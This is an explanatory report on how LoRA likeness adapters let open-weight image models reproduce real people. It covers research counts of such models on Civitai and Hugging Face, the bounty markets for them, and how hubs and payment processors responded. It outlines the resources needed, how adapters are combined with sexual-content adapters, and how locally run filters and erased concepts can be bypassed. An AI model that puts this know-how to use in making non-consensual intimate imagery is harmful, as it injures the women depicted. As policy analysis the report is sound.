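# Controls on fine-tuning open image models to reproduce real people's likenesses

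## What is a likeness adapter, and why do public weights make it hard to control?

A likeness adapter is a small add-on file that makes a general image-generating model reproduce one identifiable person. The general model, called the base model, is software such as Stable Diffusion or Flux that turns a written description into a picture. It can draw a woman on a beach, or a film star who appeared often in its training data, but it can't reproduce the likeness of somebody's neighbour. Once someone has trained an adapter on a small set of the neighbour's photographs, anyone with the adapter and the base model can generate pictures of her in almost any scene the base model can draw.

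Likeness adapters depend on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter on their own machine. Users share adapters on model hubs, websites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants on these sites built to depict identifiable people. The main worry is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person, including synthetic ones, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Hosting sites, developers, researchers and lawmakers have each tried to intervene at some point in the process. Where intervention can be effective depends mostly on how the files work.

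### How a text-to-image model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means it learned to generate pictures by learning to remove noise. During training, a program adds a random amount of noise (roughly, static) to a captioned picture, then gives the network the noisy picture, the caption and a number indicating how much noise was added. The network has to estimate the noise. Once it does this well, it can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and repeatedly estimating the noise and removing a little of it, over tens or hundreds of rounds.

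The prompt steers every round. A text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers, called an embedding, and parts of the network known as cross-attention layers let each region of the picture draw on the words that matter to it. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, combined this with a second idea, which was to run the whole procedure on a compressed version of the image instead of on its pixels. Their motive was access: at the time, training the strongest diffusion models often took hundreds of days of processor time. Stable Diffusion is the family of models built on their design. Its training minimises the following quantity, the loss:

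$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here *z* is the compressed picture, *y* is its caption and *τ_θ(y)* is the caption's embedding. The program adds noise *ε* to *z*, in an amount set by *t*, to produce *z_t*. The network's guess at that noise is *ε_θ*, and *θ* stands for all the weights. The formula is the squared error between the added noise and the guess, averaged over pictures, captions and noise levels. Training adjusts *θ* until that average is small.

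Flux, a newer model family from Black Forest Labs, uses a variant. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), which reconstructs the design from the public code, explains that the network predicts a velocity, the direction of the straight line between a noisy image and a clean one, whereas older models predict the noise itself. In the notation of *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), the noisy image is *(1 − t)x + tε* and the network's target is *ε − x*, where *x* is the clean image and *ε* is the noise. The difference hardly matters for adapters, because in both designs each training picture yields an error that a set of weights can be adjusted to reduce.

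### Teaching a model one face

Fine-tuning means continuing that training on a small new set of pictures. Naive fine-tuning on a few photographs tends to go wrong because the model loses what it had learned or just reproduces the photographs. Two papers from August 2022 avoided these problems in quite different ways, which are easiest to compare by which numbers each method changes.

Textual inversion freezes the entire model and learns one new "word", a single vector in the text encoder's vocabulary. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) found this vector by minimising the loss above, so that prompts containing the word reproduced three to five example pictures. Finding a word took them about two hours, and the result captured the gist of a subject better than its precise shape. They foresaw forged images of private individuals, but wrote that their model did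 not "preserve identity to the extent where this is a concern."

That reassurance did not last, because DreamBooth, a method published the same month (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), allows training to change every layer of the model. It ties a rare, nearly meaningless string of letters to the subject and always pairs the string with an ordinary noun such as "dog", so that training can build on what the model has already learned about dogs. To keep all dogs from starting to look like this one, DreamBooth adds a second term to the loss, which rewards the model for still reproducing its own earlier pictures of dogs in general. When 72 people compared the two methods, they judged DreamBooth more faithful to the subject in 68% of cases and textual inversion in 22%.

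The 30 subjects in that evaluation were objects and pets, so the percentages don't directly measure how well the method works on human faces. However, in one of the paper's illustrations, a model fine-tuned on four frontal photographs of a cat drew the same cat from behind, below and above. The model filled in these unseen views from what it had learned about cats in general, and it can fill in a person's body from a set of portraits in the same way. Training an adapter only on clothed photographs therefore doesn't guarantee that it won't produce nude images, because the base model supplies whatever the photographs don't show.

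### Low-rank adaptation

DreamBooth's drawback is bulk, since each subject costs a complete new copy of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) removes it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised the method at Microsoft for language models, and image-model users took it up later. A neural network is largely a stack of big matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* exactly as it was and learns a correction to add to it:

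$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, so their product has the same shape as *W* and can be added to it. The user chooses the rank *r*, which is small, and the constant *α* scales the correction. *B* starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect before training, which changes only *A* and *B*.

This approach is based on the assumption that teaching a model one new thing requires a change along only a few directions, however large the matrix. Hu and colleagues found that on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the full rank was 12,288.

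Greenberg gives the width of FLUX.1 as 3,072 features, and *EagleDepth* (2026) gives the same figure for FLUX.2-klein-4B, a smaller recent model. A square matrix of that width has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 entries. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 numbers for each of *A* and *B*, or 98,304 in all, which is about 1% of the original. If the same 1% held across a four-billion-parameter model, the adapter would have about 40 million numbers and take up roughly 80 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with 8 gigabytes for the model. Some adapters have a higher rank. *EagleDepth* reports a rank-256 adapter for estimating distances in photographs, which works out at a sixth of the matrix.

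Several things follow from this, and most of them are bad news for anyone hoping to control the files.

Adapters are easy to store and copy. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut a saved model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and calculated that a hundred adapted versions would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for full copies. A hub, or an individual with a spare hard drive, can host tens of thousands of adapters at modest expense.

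Training a likeness adapter takes less memory than retraining the whole model, because the model's original weights stay frozen and the computer doesn't have to store the data needed to update them.

An adapter's changes are added to the model's weights, so a user can merge an adapter into the model, subtract it again, swap it for another, or apply two together. One adapter may reproduce a person's face while another adds a visual style or a type of sexual content. A moderator who inspects the likeness adapter can't see what it will be combined with, and may find only ordinary portraits.

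### What it costs to make one

Hawkins and colleagues report that making a likeness adapter requires as few as 20 photographs, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and about 15 minutes. These figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from adapter makers' own descriptions and public tutorials, including a video that advertised the 15 minutes, and nobody ran a controlled test of how good a 15-minute adapter is. Some of the most popular adapters cited around 200 photographs.

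Laboratory reports give similar figures, however. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023), a study of how to protect photographs, used four pictures per person and 15 minutes on a data-centre processor for the more demanding DreamBooth method. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) ran its experiments entirely on one GeForce RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Making an adapter therefore takes a good gaming computer and the pictures from a social-media account, which excludes very few people as targets and not many as makers.

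### One photograph and no training

Some newer tools can put a particular person into a synthetic image without an adapter, a set of photographs, or any training on that person.

Image-editing models take a photograph and an instruction. FLUX.1 Kontext, which Black Forest Labs released in 2025, converts the photograph into the same kind of compressed tokens that it uses for its output and processes them together. The person's appearance is an input, like a prompt, and the weights don't change. Batifol and colleagues present this as personalisation without fine-tuning or LoRA training, and report three to five seconds per image. Face-reference models such as IP-Adapter and InstantID do something similar when generating images from scratch. They use an extra component, trained once on many images, to feed the features of a supplied picture into the process. Despite its name, IP-Adapter is not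 a likeness adapter in the sense used here, because it is one general component for all subjects. Image-to-video models animate a still photograph.

In 2025 these tools still had a weakness that adapters lack. *Training for Identity, Inference for Controllability* (2025) shows FLUX.1 Kontext losing the person's identity, or drawing the head far too large, when the instruction changed the composition a lot, for instance from a close-up portrait to a full-length figure. The paper proposes a rival method, and its comparison uses selected examples. The tools have also changed since then. According to NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b* page, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, a small model by current standards, both generates images from text and edits from several reference images at once.

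Adapters are much easier to control than editing models. An adapter is a lasting file, usually labeled with the person's name, so a hub can find and delete it. An editing model creates no such file for each person, because the same general file works for every user and every victim. Some of the abuse has already moved to editing models.

### Why a filter that ships with the weights is optional

Developers attach safeguards to their models, but the safeguards differ between a model on a company's server and one on a user's disk. The developer's statement on NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* page describes both cases. For the version that runs on Black Forest Labs' servers, filters check prompts, uploaded pictures and outputs, and businesses that build on the service cannot adjust or remove the filters for NCII and child sexual abuse material. For the downloadable version, the repository "includes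 filters", and the licence requires users to run them or review images by hand.

That obligation is legal, and nothing technical enforces it. A filter is separate software that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. A company can keep the filter running on its own server, but the owner of a private computer can turn it off without changing the images the model produces. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, a proposal for making weights resist harmful training, say that licences and bundled safety checks "do not have real enforcing power." Hawkins and colleagues reach the same judgement about filters on locally run models.

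Black Forest Labs has tried to back up its licence by warning, in the model card in its *FLUX.2 dev* repository, that it may approach known deployers at random to verify that they use filters or manual review. This could well influence an identifiable business, but it can do little about a private user whom the company has no reason to know. Such a user will still have left some trace if he downloaded the model from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page, which requires him to log in, share his contact information and accept the conditions. The smaller FLUX.2 [klein] 4B comes with even fewer controls, because Black Forest Labs lists it under Apache 2.0, a general software licence with no clause on what users may depict.

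A developer can also build resistance into the weights. Black Forest Labs (2026) describes rounds of fine-tuning that suppress certain concepts before release, so that the model fails to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) from a prompt or an uploaded photograph. Someone running the model can't simply leave this out, as they could a filter. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, and Zheng and Yeh found that LoRA quickly restored artistic styles and objects that other researchers had erased from a model.

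Developers also cannot recall weights once they are released. The think tank Centre for Future Generations writes in *Beyond the binary* that open-weight models in general "cannot be contained" after release. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, reaches a slightly milder conclusion. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when weights are open. The milder conclusion seems right here, because the developer loses the ability to check each image but other people can still act.

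### How researchers measure a likeness

To say whether an adapter works, or whether a defence has spoiled it, researchers need a number for how much a generated face resembles the real one. The usual choice is an identity score from a face-recognition model. ArcFace, a common one, turns a face into a list of 512 numbers, and *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explains the property that makes the list useful: different pictures of one person land close together, and different people land apart. *Anti-DreamBooth* defines a score on this basis that later work on protecting photographs often reuses. In symbols,

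$$s(x) = \cos\big(f(x),\, m\big), \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)$$

where *x* is the generated image, *f* the recognition model, and *m* the average over *n* real photographs of the person. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. With no defence in place, generated portraits in that study averaged 0.63 on one set of 50 people and 0.68 on another. They dropped to 0.48 and 0.44 when the prompt asked for a slightly different kind of portrait, which is a warning against reading much into a single figure. A companion measure counts how often the software finds no face at all, because an image without a detectable face has no identity score to report.

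Likeness scores from different papers are rarely comparable. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) averages the similarity to four real photographs. The 2025 study on facial resemblance uses a different recognition model and reports a distance, so lower is better. That study also measures how far real photographs of a person are from that person's own mean, a baseline many others lack. This distance averaged 0.13 and ranged from 0.05 to 0.22. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.5 is a failed likeness or a convincing one.

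The score also measures only the face. It ignores other things that can identify the victim, such as a tattoo, a familiar bedroom or a caption with her name. A defence that lowers the score makes the face less like hers according to one piece of software, but her classmates may still recognise her. Whether they do is more closely tied to the harm than the score is.

### Where someone can intervene

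Between a person's photographs and a finished image there are six places where somebody could act.

| Point of control | Who can act | What they can do | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's photographs | The person, or a site that hosts the pictures | Add a protective perturbation, a faint change meant to spoil training | Clean photographs already in circulation |
| The base model | The developer, before release | Filter training data, erase concepts, alter the weights so that later training fails | Older models that people already hold; further training |
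| Adapter training | Companies that sell training as a service | Refuse real people, demand proof of consent, mark the result | Training at home |
| The model hub | Civitai, Hugging Face and similar sites | Ban, review and delete files, suspend uploaders | Saved copies and other sites |
| Hosted generation | Whoever runs the server | Check prompts, uploads and outputs | Running the model locally |
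| The finished image | Social platforms, police, courts | Detect, remove, prosecute | Images that nobody reports; harm already done |

Someone who trains an adapter and generates images on their own computer bypasses the checks at training services and hosted generators. The only controls that can still affect them are those applied earlier, to the photographs or the base model, or later, when they upload the adapter or send someone a picture. Watermarks added during training have the same limit. *Catch You Everything Everywhere* (2023) proposes embedding a watermark in the concept that textual inversion learns, which would help a training service mark what its customers make, but someone working alone and intending abuse has no reason to add one.

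The last column of the table also shows why deletions and refusals are weak evidence of success. When one site blocks an activity, the activity may stop, or it may move to another site or method, which criminologists call displacement. The number of removed files is the same in both cases.

Any of these controls has to allow for legitimate likeness adapters. The study on facial resemblance was about professional headshots, which customers order of themselves. A performer can agree to an adapter of her face and let a studio use it for agreed scenes, and adult performers can do the same for sexual material. Satire is a harder case, because a cartoonist who puts a head of government in a clown suit has not asked permission, and most people would not want a rule that required it. All these adapters have the same form as an abusive one. Nothing in *A* and *B* records whether the person agreed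 or what the next user intends, so a hub or training service needs evidence from outside the file to tell them apart.

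## How many likeness adapters have been shared, and whom do they depict?

Judging by the titles, tags and descriptions that uploaders wrote, Civitai hosted about 34,000 models of real people at the end of 2024, and the great majority depicted women. Published counts rely on this text because the surest way to find out whom an adapter depicts is to generate pictures with it, which would mean making thousands more unwanted images of the people concerned.

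Most of the research is about Civitai, which had about 3 million registered users in late 2024 and lets outside programs read its labels. The site permitted non-sexual likenesses of real people until it banned them in May 2025. All the counts of its files and paid requests predate the ban, so nobody can infer from them how many files are there now.

### Two counts of one site

Uploaders on Civitai can attach searchable tags to a model, including "Celebrity". Hawkins and colleagues collected the details of every model with that tag. They treated the tag as the sign of a deepfake model because an initial look had found almost only photorealistic likenesses, usually with the person's name in the title. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five also had a LoRA tag.

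*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covered 231,252 models on Civitai and the details of 40.6 million generated images. The first large study of the site, *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), covered 87,000 models and 2 million images. Wagner and Cetinic counted likenesses using the "person of interest" flag in Civitai's records, which marks models that imitate a real individual. They found the flag on 33,804 adapters, about 15% of all the adapters in their data.

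The two totals differ by less than 2%, so a gross counting error is unlikely. This agreement is limited confirmation, though, because both labels come from the same site and both counts leave out any file with neither label. Neither study compares its list with the other's, and if the lists overlap only in part, the real number was higher than both totals.

Wagner and Cetinic found that many uploaders had altered the spelling of names in their titles to evade moderation. Those files were counted because they still carried the flag. The count would have missed any file with a disguised name and no flag, and nobody knows how many of those there were. It could also include files that don't depict a real person, since uploaders can label those "Celebrity" too.

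### Who the subjects are

To find out how many different people the files depicted, Wagner and Cetinic restored the altered spellings and used software to pick out personal names. They then asked DeepSeek, a language model, to infer each person's likely profession and country. After merging files of the same person and dropping fictional characters, groups and uncertain cases, they had 16,078 names. The adapters therefore covered a wide range of people, with an average of no more than about two adapters per person.

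Nearly all the subjects were women. Most uploaders of "Celebrity" models gave no gender tag, but 6,883 models were tagged "female" and 99 "male". Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Hawkins and colleagues produced a firmer figure by manually reviewing 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified 2,083 that were meant to depict identifiable people (the subtotals in the paper add up to 2,081) and judged each subject's gender from the name. Models of women made up 96% of these and 98% of their downloads on Civitai.

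The skew towards women among likeness models partly reflects what Civitai's users like to depict in general. Wagner and Cetinic ran gender-recognition software on a sample of about 40,600 images from the site and found roughly six female figures for every male one. Among the hand-labelled likeness models, women outnumbered men by about 27 to one. The two ratios measure different things, but the gap is so wide that a general taste for pictures of women can't fully explain it.

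Most of the people researchers could identify were well known. The top 100 included 46 models of women who work in film and television, 25 of musicians, 14 of adult film performers and 13 of internet personalities. In the larger set of 16,078 people, actors were again the most common group, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men.

Not everyone depicted was famous. Hawkins and colleagues found 1,165 "Celebrity" models with an Instagram tag, 504 with a YouTube tag, 317 with a tag for the streaming site Twitch and 287 with a TikTok tag. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

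Both methods are bad at finding private individuals. A man who uploads a model of his ex-girlfriend has little reason to tag it "Celebrity". Even if the file carried the "person of interest" flag, a language model would probably fail to identify her by name, and Wagner and Cetinic left out entries where the model's answer was uncertain. The long list of actors therefore reflects both whom uploaders choose and how the researchers searched.

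### Who uploads them

The files came from 2,804 accounts. Hawkins and colleagues report that one account had uploaded 975 models, while 1,397 had uploaded only one each. That leaves 1,406 accounts with about 32,000 models between them, an average of roughly 23 each. The half of accounts that had uploaded more than one model contributed 96% of the total.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning users could help reduce the flow of these adapters, and these numbers support that idea for Civitai itself. A moderation team could plausibly review 1,400 accounts, a much smaller job than reviewing 34,000 files. But a banned user with 23 adapters on a hard drive can open a new account or upload the files elsewhere.

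### Flux, and the contrast with Hugging Face

Uploads had grown since late 2022, but they jumped in August 2024, the month in which Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, uploaders were adding almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that Flux caused the jump, because it produced better pictures and was cheap to adapt. The timing alone can't establish that. The hand-labelled set gives the idea some further support:

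| Models examined | Number | Likenesses of real people | Downloads of those likenesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 (11%) | 759,049 in total |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) | 721,705 in total |
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) | 2,280 a month |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 (14.5%) | 75,632 a month |

On Civitai, a Flux adapter was about three times as likely as a Stable Diffusion adapter to depict a real person. The Flux likenesses drew nearly as many downloads in five months as the Stable Diffusion ones had in about two years. The share of Flux LoRAs that depicted real people rose steadily after Flux's release and reached 44.3% in December 2024.

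The December figure of 44.3% describes LoRAs that gained downloads quickly. Hawkins and colleagues searched for models with "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in the name, and on Civitai they kept only LoRAs with at least 250 downloads, a total that December uploads had had little time to reach. If likenesses gain downloads faster than other LoRAs, their share of all Flux LoRAs was lower than 44.3%. The name search also missed many models. It found 1,884 likenesses on Civitai, where more than 34,000 models had the "Celebrity" tag.

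The same search found only 197 likenesses on Hugging Face. That site probably did have fewer than Civitai, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Hugging Face had no equivalent of the "Celebrity" tag, so the researchers had only the name search, which would have missed a file named only after its subject. The likenesses they found there were downloaded often. Hugging Face publishes monthly downloads but no lifetime total, and the 197 files had about 78,000 downloads a month, or nearly 400 each. The 1,884 on Civitai averaged just under 800 each over their whole existence.

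*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, an article from the technology news site 404 Media, used Wagner and Cetinic's data to trace Civitai models that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face.

### Paying someone else to make one

Civitai users could also commission an adapter, so they didn't need the skill or hardware to make one themselves. In autumn 2023 the site introduced "bounties", public requests with a reward attached. The requester writes a description, uploads example images and offers a reward in Buzz, the site's virtual currency, which costs a dollar per thousand. Other users submit entries, and the requester rewards the best.

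Many early bounties sought likenesses of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. The publication also found at least one for a private person with no significant online presence. An Instagram influencer targeted by a bounty told 404 Media that she did not know what she could do about it, since "the internet seems like a place out of control."

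Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, gathered 4,847 public bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About 61% were for a LoRA, and 84% ended with an award, which means people usually got what they asked for. Both percentages cover all bounties, including the many for cartoon characters and art styles, so they don't establish how often requests for a real person's likeness succeeded.

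Ghosh and colleagues confirmed that 323 of the bounties, just under 7%, requested likenesses of real people. They first divided the bounties by Civitai's ratings of the example images, then used the language model GPT-4.1 to identify likeness requests. They gave it the text and images of bounties with no explicit images, but only the titles and descriptions of the explicit ones, because such models refuse to process very explicit images. A human reviewer checked every request GPT-4.1 had flagged and rejected 23.

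This procedure removes false alarms well but is less good at catching requests the language model missed. In a trial on 150 non-explicit bounties, GPT-4.1's labels matched the human's on all 12 deepfake requests, so it probably missed few of those. But among the explicit bounties, it would have missed any request that identified the woman only by her photograph. The undercount is therefore likely to be worst for explicit requests, which cause the most concern.

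Of the 323 requests, 290 were for women, 32 for men and one for a non-binary person. Actors were again by far the largest group. Only 24 requests were rated explicit, but the rating doesn't cover how requesters use the files they receive. Someone who wants sexual images of an actress can post a few red-carpet photographs, ask for a LoRA and generate the images privately.

Four of the requesters effectively claimed to have consent. Three said they were the person in the pictures. The fourth said the person was their wife, but only after other users questioned the ethics of the request. Ghosh and colleagues point out that such claims are hard to verify, and that a wife in this position has no way to confirm or deny that she agreed.

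A minority of users posted a disproportionate share of the requests, though the pattern was milder than it was for uploads. Ghosh and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lvert x_i - x_j\rvert}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of requesters and *x_i* is the number of bounties that requester *i* posted. *G* is 0 if everyone posted the same number and approaches 1 if one person out of very many posted them all. It was 0.45 for deepfake requests, 0.41 for non-explicit bounties and 0.37 for explicit ones. The most active fifth of deepfake requesters posted about 56% of the deepfake requests, so suspending all of them would still have left about 44% of the requests, and policing supply looks easier than policing requests.

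Civitai displayed a notice on some bounties for a real person's likeness. It appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit deepfake requests but only 58.3% of the explicit ones, even though the site's rules already prohibited sexual depictions of real people. The second percentage is imprecise because there were only 24 explicit requests, 14 with the notice and 10 without, but the gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. The notice only provided information, and requests that carried it were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues collected them.

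Money doesn't seem to have driven most of the supply. Users can tip the makers of models in Buzz, and Hawkins and colleagues found that all the "Celebrity" models together had received almost 1.5 million Buzz, or roughly $1,500, which is about four cents per model. Attention may have been a stronger incentive. Wei and colleagues' earlier study of Civitai found that creators of abusive content often became more prominent on the site, according to a summary by Ghosh and colleagues.

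### How much of this is sexual abuse?

None of these studies measured how many of the adapters people used to make sexual images, but Hawkins and colleagues checked the models' tags for signs of such use. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy", and about 9% had a tag identifying the subject as a pornographic performer. Only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" ("not safe for work", the usual label for explicit material).

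These figures can understate or overstate sexual use. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders who had such images in mind had good reason not to mention it, and the tiny number of "nude" tags is weak evidence of innocent use. People also call a picture of a woman in an evening dress "sexy". The word "porn" appeared 765 times in the models' descriptions, but some descriptions mentioned pornography to discourage it.

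The hand-labelled set has a similar problem. Hawkins and colleagues classed 257 of its likeness models, about 12%, as sexual. Most were included under a rule that counted any model whose subject had appeared in adult films. The category therefore mostly reflects the subject's occupation, and it could easily miss an adapter made for sexual purposes that depicts a schoolteacher.

Wagner and Cetinic looked at different evidence, the training captions that some adapter files retain. Among popular adapters of real people, 42.6% had captions containing terms from the vocabulary of an anime image board, where explicit terms are common. But captioning software adds these terms automatically, and many describe only things like a red dress or a white background. The purposes of the 30 most-downloaded adapters on the site seem more informative. Several were for generating sexual anatomy, and one had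 a name that referred to making clothed people appear naked. A visitor could download one of these and combine it with a likeness adapter.

The same study found that the share of Civitai's images rated above the mildest content level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This is good evidence of the site's general direction, but poor evidence about images of real people, because the measure includes revealing clothes and violence and doesn't separate real subjects from invented ones. The site also didn't allow users to post sexual images of real people.

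Download counts are no better as a measure of abuse, because one download may lead to no images or to thousands. The site has no record of what happens on a user's own computer, and it doesn't count the copies people pass on to one another. The "Celebrity" models averaged about 430 downloads each, and the top 100 accounted for only a tenth of the total, so demand was spread across many models.

Some of that sharing is public but happens outside the sites most researchers studied. In *It Takes a Forum*, Butler (2026) found 156 LoRA files depicting 141 female celebrities on 4chan between June and November 2025, and *Monet* (2026) extends the study of harmful models to several hubs. Sharing in private groups is harder to detect, and researchers cannot see adapters that are never shared. For example, someone who trains a model of a classmate on her holiday pictures does not need to upload it.

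## What rules do model hubs set, and how do they enforce them?

A model hub can delete any file on its own servers once it knows what the file does, but it can't remove adapters that people keep to themselves or share privately. The two hubs that researchers have studied most have different rules. Civitai has banned all likenesses of real people, including innocent ones, since May 2025. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent, and in the cases journalists have documented, it removed files after the journalists sent it links to them.

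### Civitai's rule before the ban

For its first two and a half years, Civitai let users upload an adapter of a real person as long as nobody posted sexual images of that person on the site. Anyone depicted could ask Civitai to remove the adapter. The site also hosted adapters for very specific sex acts.

In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media reporter Maiberg (2025) describes what followed in online groups devoted to NCII, where he saw members combine the two kinds of file on their own or rented machines, then post the results to porn sites, Telegram and social media. The pictures never appeared on Civitai, so its moderators had nothing to remove. Maiberg concludes that the site's policies "did little to diminish" its role in the abuse.

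In December 2023, Civitai began to block prompts that paired a celebrity's name with sexual terms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The block applied to the site's own image generator and did not affect adapters that people had already downloaded.

### How payment companies forced the ban

Civitai sells memberships and a virtual currency, Buzz, so it needs a payment processor, a company that handles card transactions for merchants. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that in April 2025, under pressure from processors, Civitai stopped paying creators for content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. Civitai told users that "some things have to change in order to continue operating." The same update banned several kinds of fictional material, including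 hypnosis and pictures of guns pointed at people.

Civitai lost its card payments despite these concessions. Its *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) warned users on 20 May that the card processor would leave on Friday 23 May. The processor left a day early. Civitai said that some payment companies class generative-AI sites as high risk, especially sites with adult material from users, even when the material is legal. When some users asked why the site didn't restore the old rules, Civitai replied that processors specialising in riskier businesses had required the changes before they would begin talks.

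On the day card payments stopped working on its site, Civitai announced a ban on "any depiction of a real person, regardless of context or rating" (*Policy Update*, 2025). The ban covered both famous and private people. It also covered fan art of a film character if the art showed the actor, and Civitai gave the example of Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face.

Civitai attributed the ban to new laws and to the payment partners it hoped to win. It cited the Take It Down Act, a United States statute on non-consensual intimate images signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. The payment partners seem to have mattered more, because Civitai wrote that it had to finish the removals that week "to prepare for their service". The ban also went well beyond the Take It Down Act, which gives a site no reason to remove clothed likenesses of actors such as Harrison Ford.

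Civitai enforced the ban by deleting at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media, which relied on Wagner and Cetinic's records. Users saved many of these models and re-uploaded them elsewhere.

In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models and generating images, "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and depictions of real celebrities (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, 2025). It also switched off a tool that let users import their Civitai models. In its announcement, quoted by 404 Media, Tensor.Art cited "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations" and said that the import tool had drawn it into the controversy over Civitai.

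### Where Civitai's rule stands in late 2026

Civitai regained card payments by separating its safe-for-work content from the rest. In October 2025, it relaunched Civitai Green, a safe-for-work site with its own currency and card payments (Civitai, 2025). In April 2026, it split its main service between civitai.com and civitai.red, with mature content allowed only on civitai.red, according to *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a page by its competitor Sogni.

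The ban on real people still appears to be in force. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Civitai's changelogs, lists revisions to the terms of civitai.red in September 2026 and of both sites in October. The revisions cover matters such as violence against minors, and none changes the rule on real people.

Civitai also promised in May 2025 to work with industry partners on ways to verify consent, which might let it bring some likeness models back. Its changelogs from August to November 2026 don't mention such a system. The closest feature they mention applies to one particular video model, where users must confirm that they have the right to train on it and share the result. Civitai doesn't describe any check of these confirmations.

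Civitai still lets users post bounties for custom adapters, and in November 2026 it added a service for hiring creators to make work such as a LoRA. The ban also covers these commissions, but other users are less likely to notice and report a real person's face in a private order than in a public bounty.

### Hugging Face's consent rule

Hugging Face has no blanket ban on models that reproduce real people's likenesses. Its policy restricts sexual content "created without explicit consent", according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Another clause in that record describes consent as "a core value" in judging content outside the company's listed categories. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, Hugging Face said it wanted the policy to cover consent to "how people's identities and expressions are represented."

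It is unclear how a rule about sexual content applies to an adapter, which is a file of numbers and contains no pictures. The rule seems to clearly cover an adapter whose filename indicates a pornographic purpose. But 404 Media pointed out that the policy doesn't explicitly forbid models of real people, so an adapter with a neutral label may be allowed even though it can produce the same images. GitHub, a code-hosting site, has a rule better suited to tools. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy prohibits projects "designed for" making sexually explicit media of people without their consent, and moderators judge each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. Applying this rule still depends on the maker leaving some evidence of purpose.

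Hugging Face asks uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse before they publish, but according to ConductAtlas's summary, this duty applies only to material that could help produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist content. It does not cover sexual images of adults.

Two investigations by Transformer, a publication about AI policy, best show how Hugging Face enforces the consent rule. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published in July 2025, found dozens of adapters, with explicit filenames, for making pornography of female celebrities. One, for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been online for almost five months. Hugging Face removed some of the files after Transformer sent it their addresses, but left others up and did not ban the prolific uploaders. A spokesperson said the team was "always working on identifying content"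 that broke the guidelines, but did not answer when asked whether the company searched for such files itself.

A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one account with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. Most of the uploaders from the first investigation still had accounts, although some or all of their files were gone.

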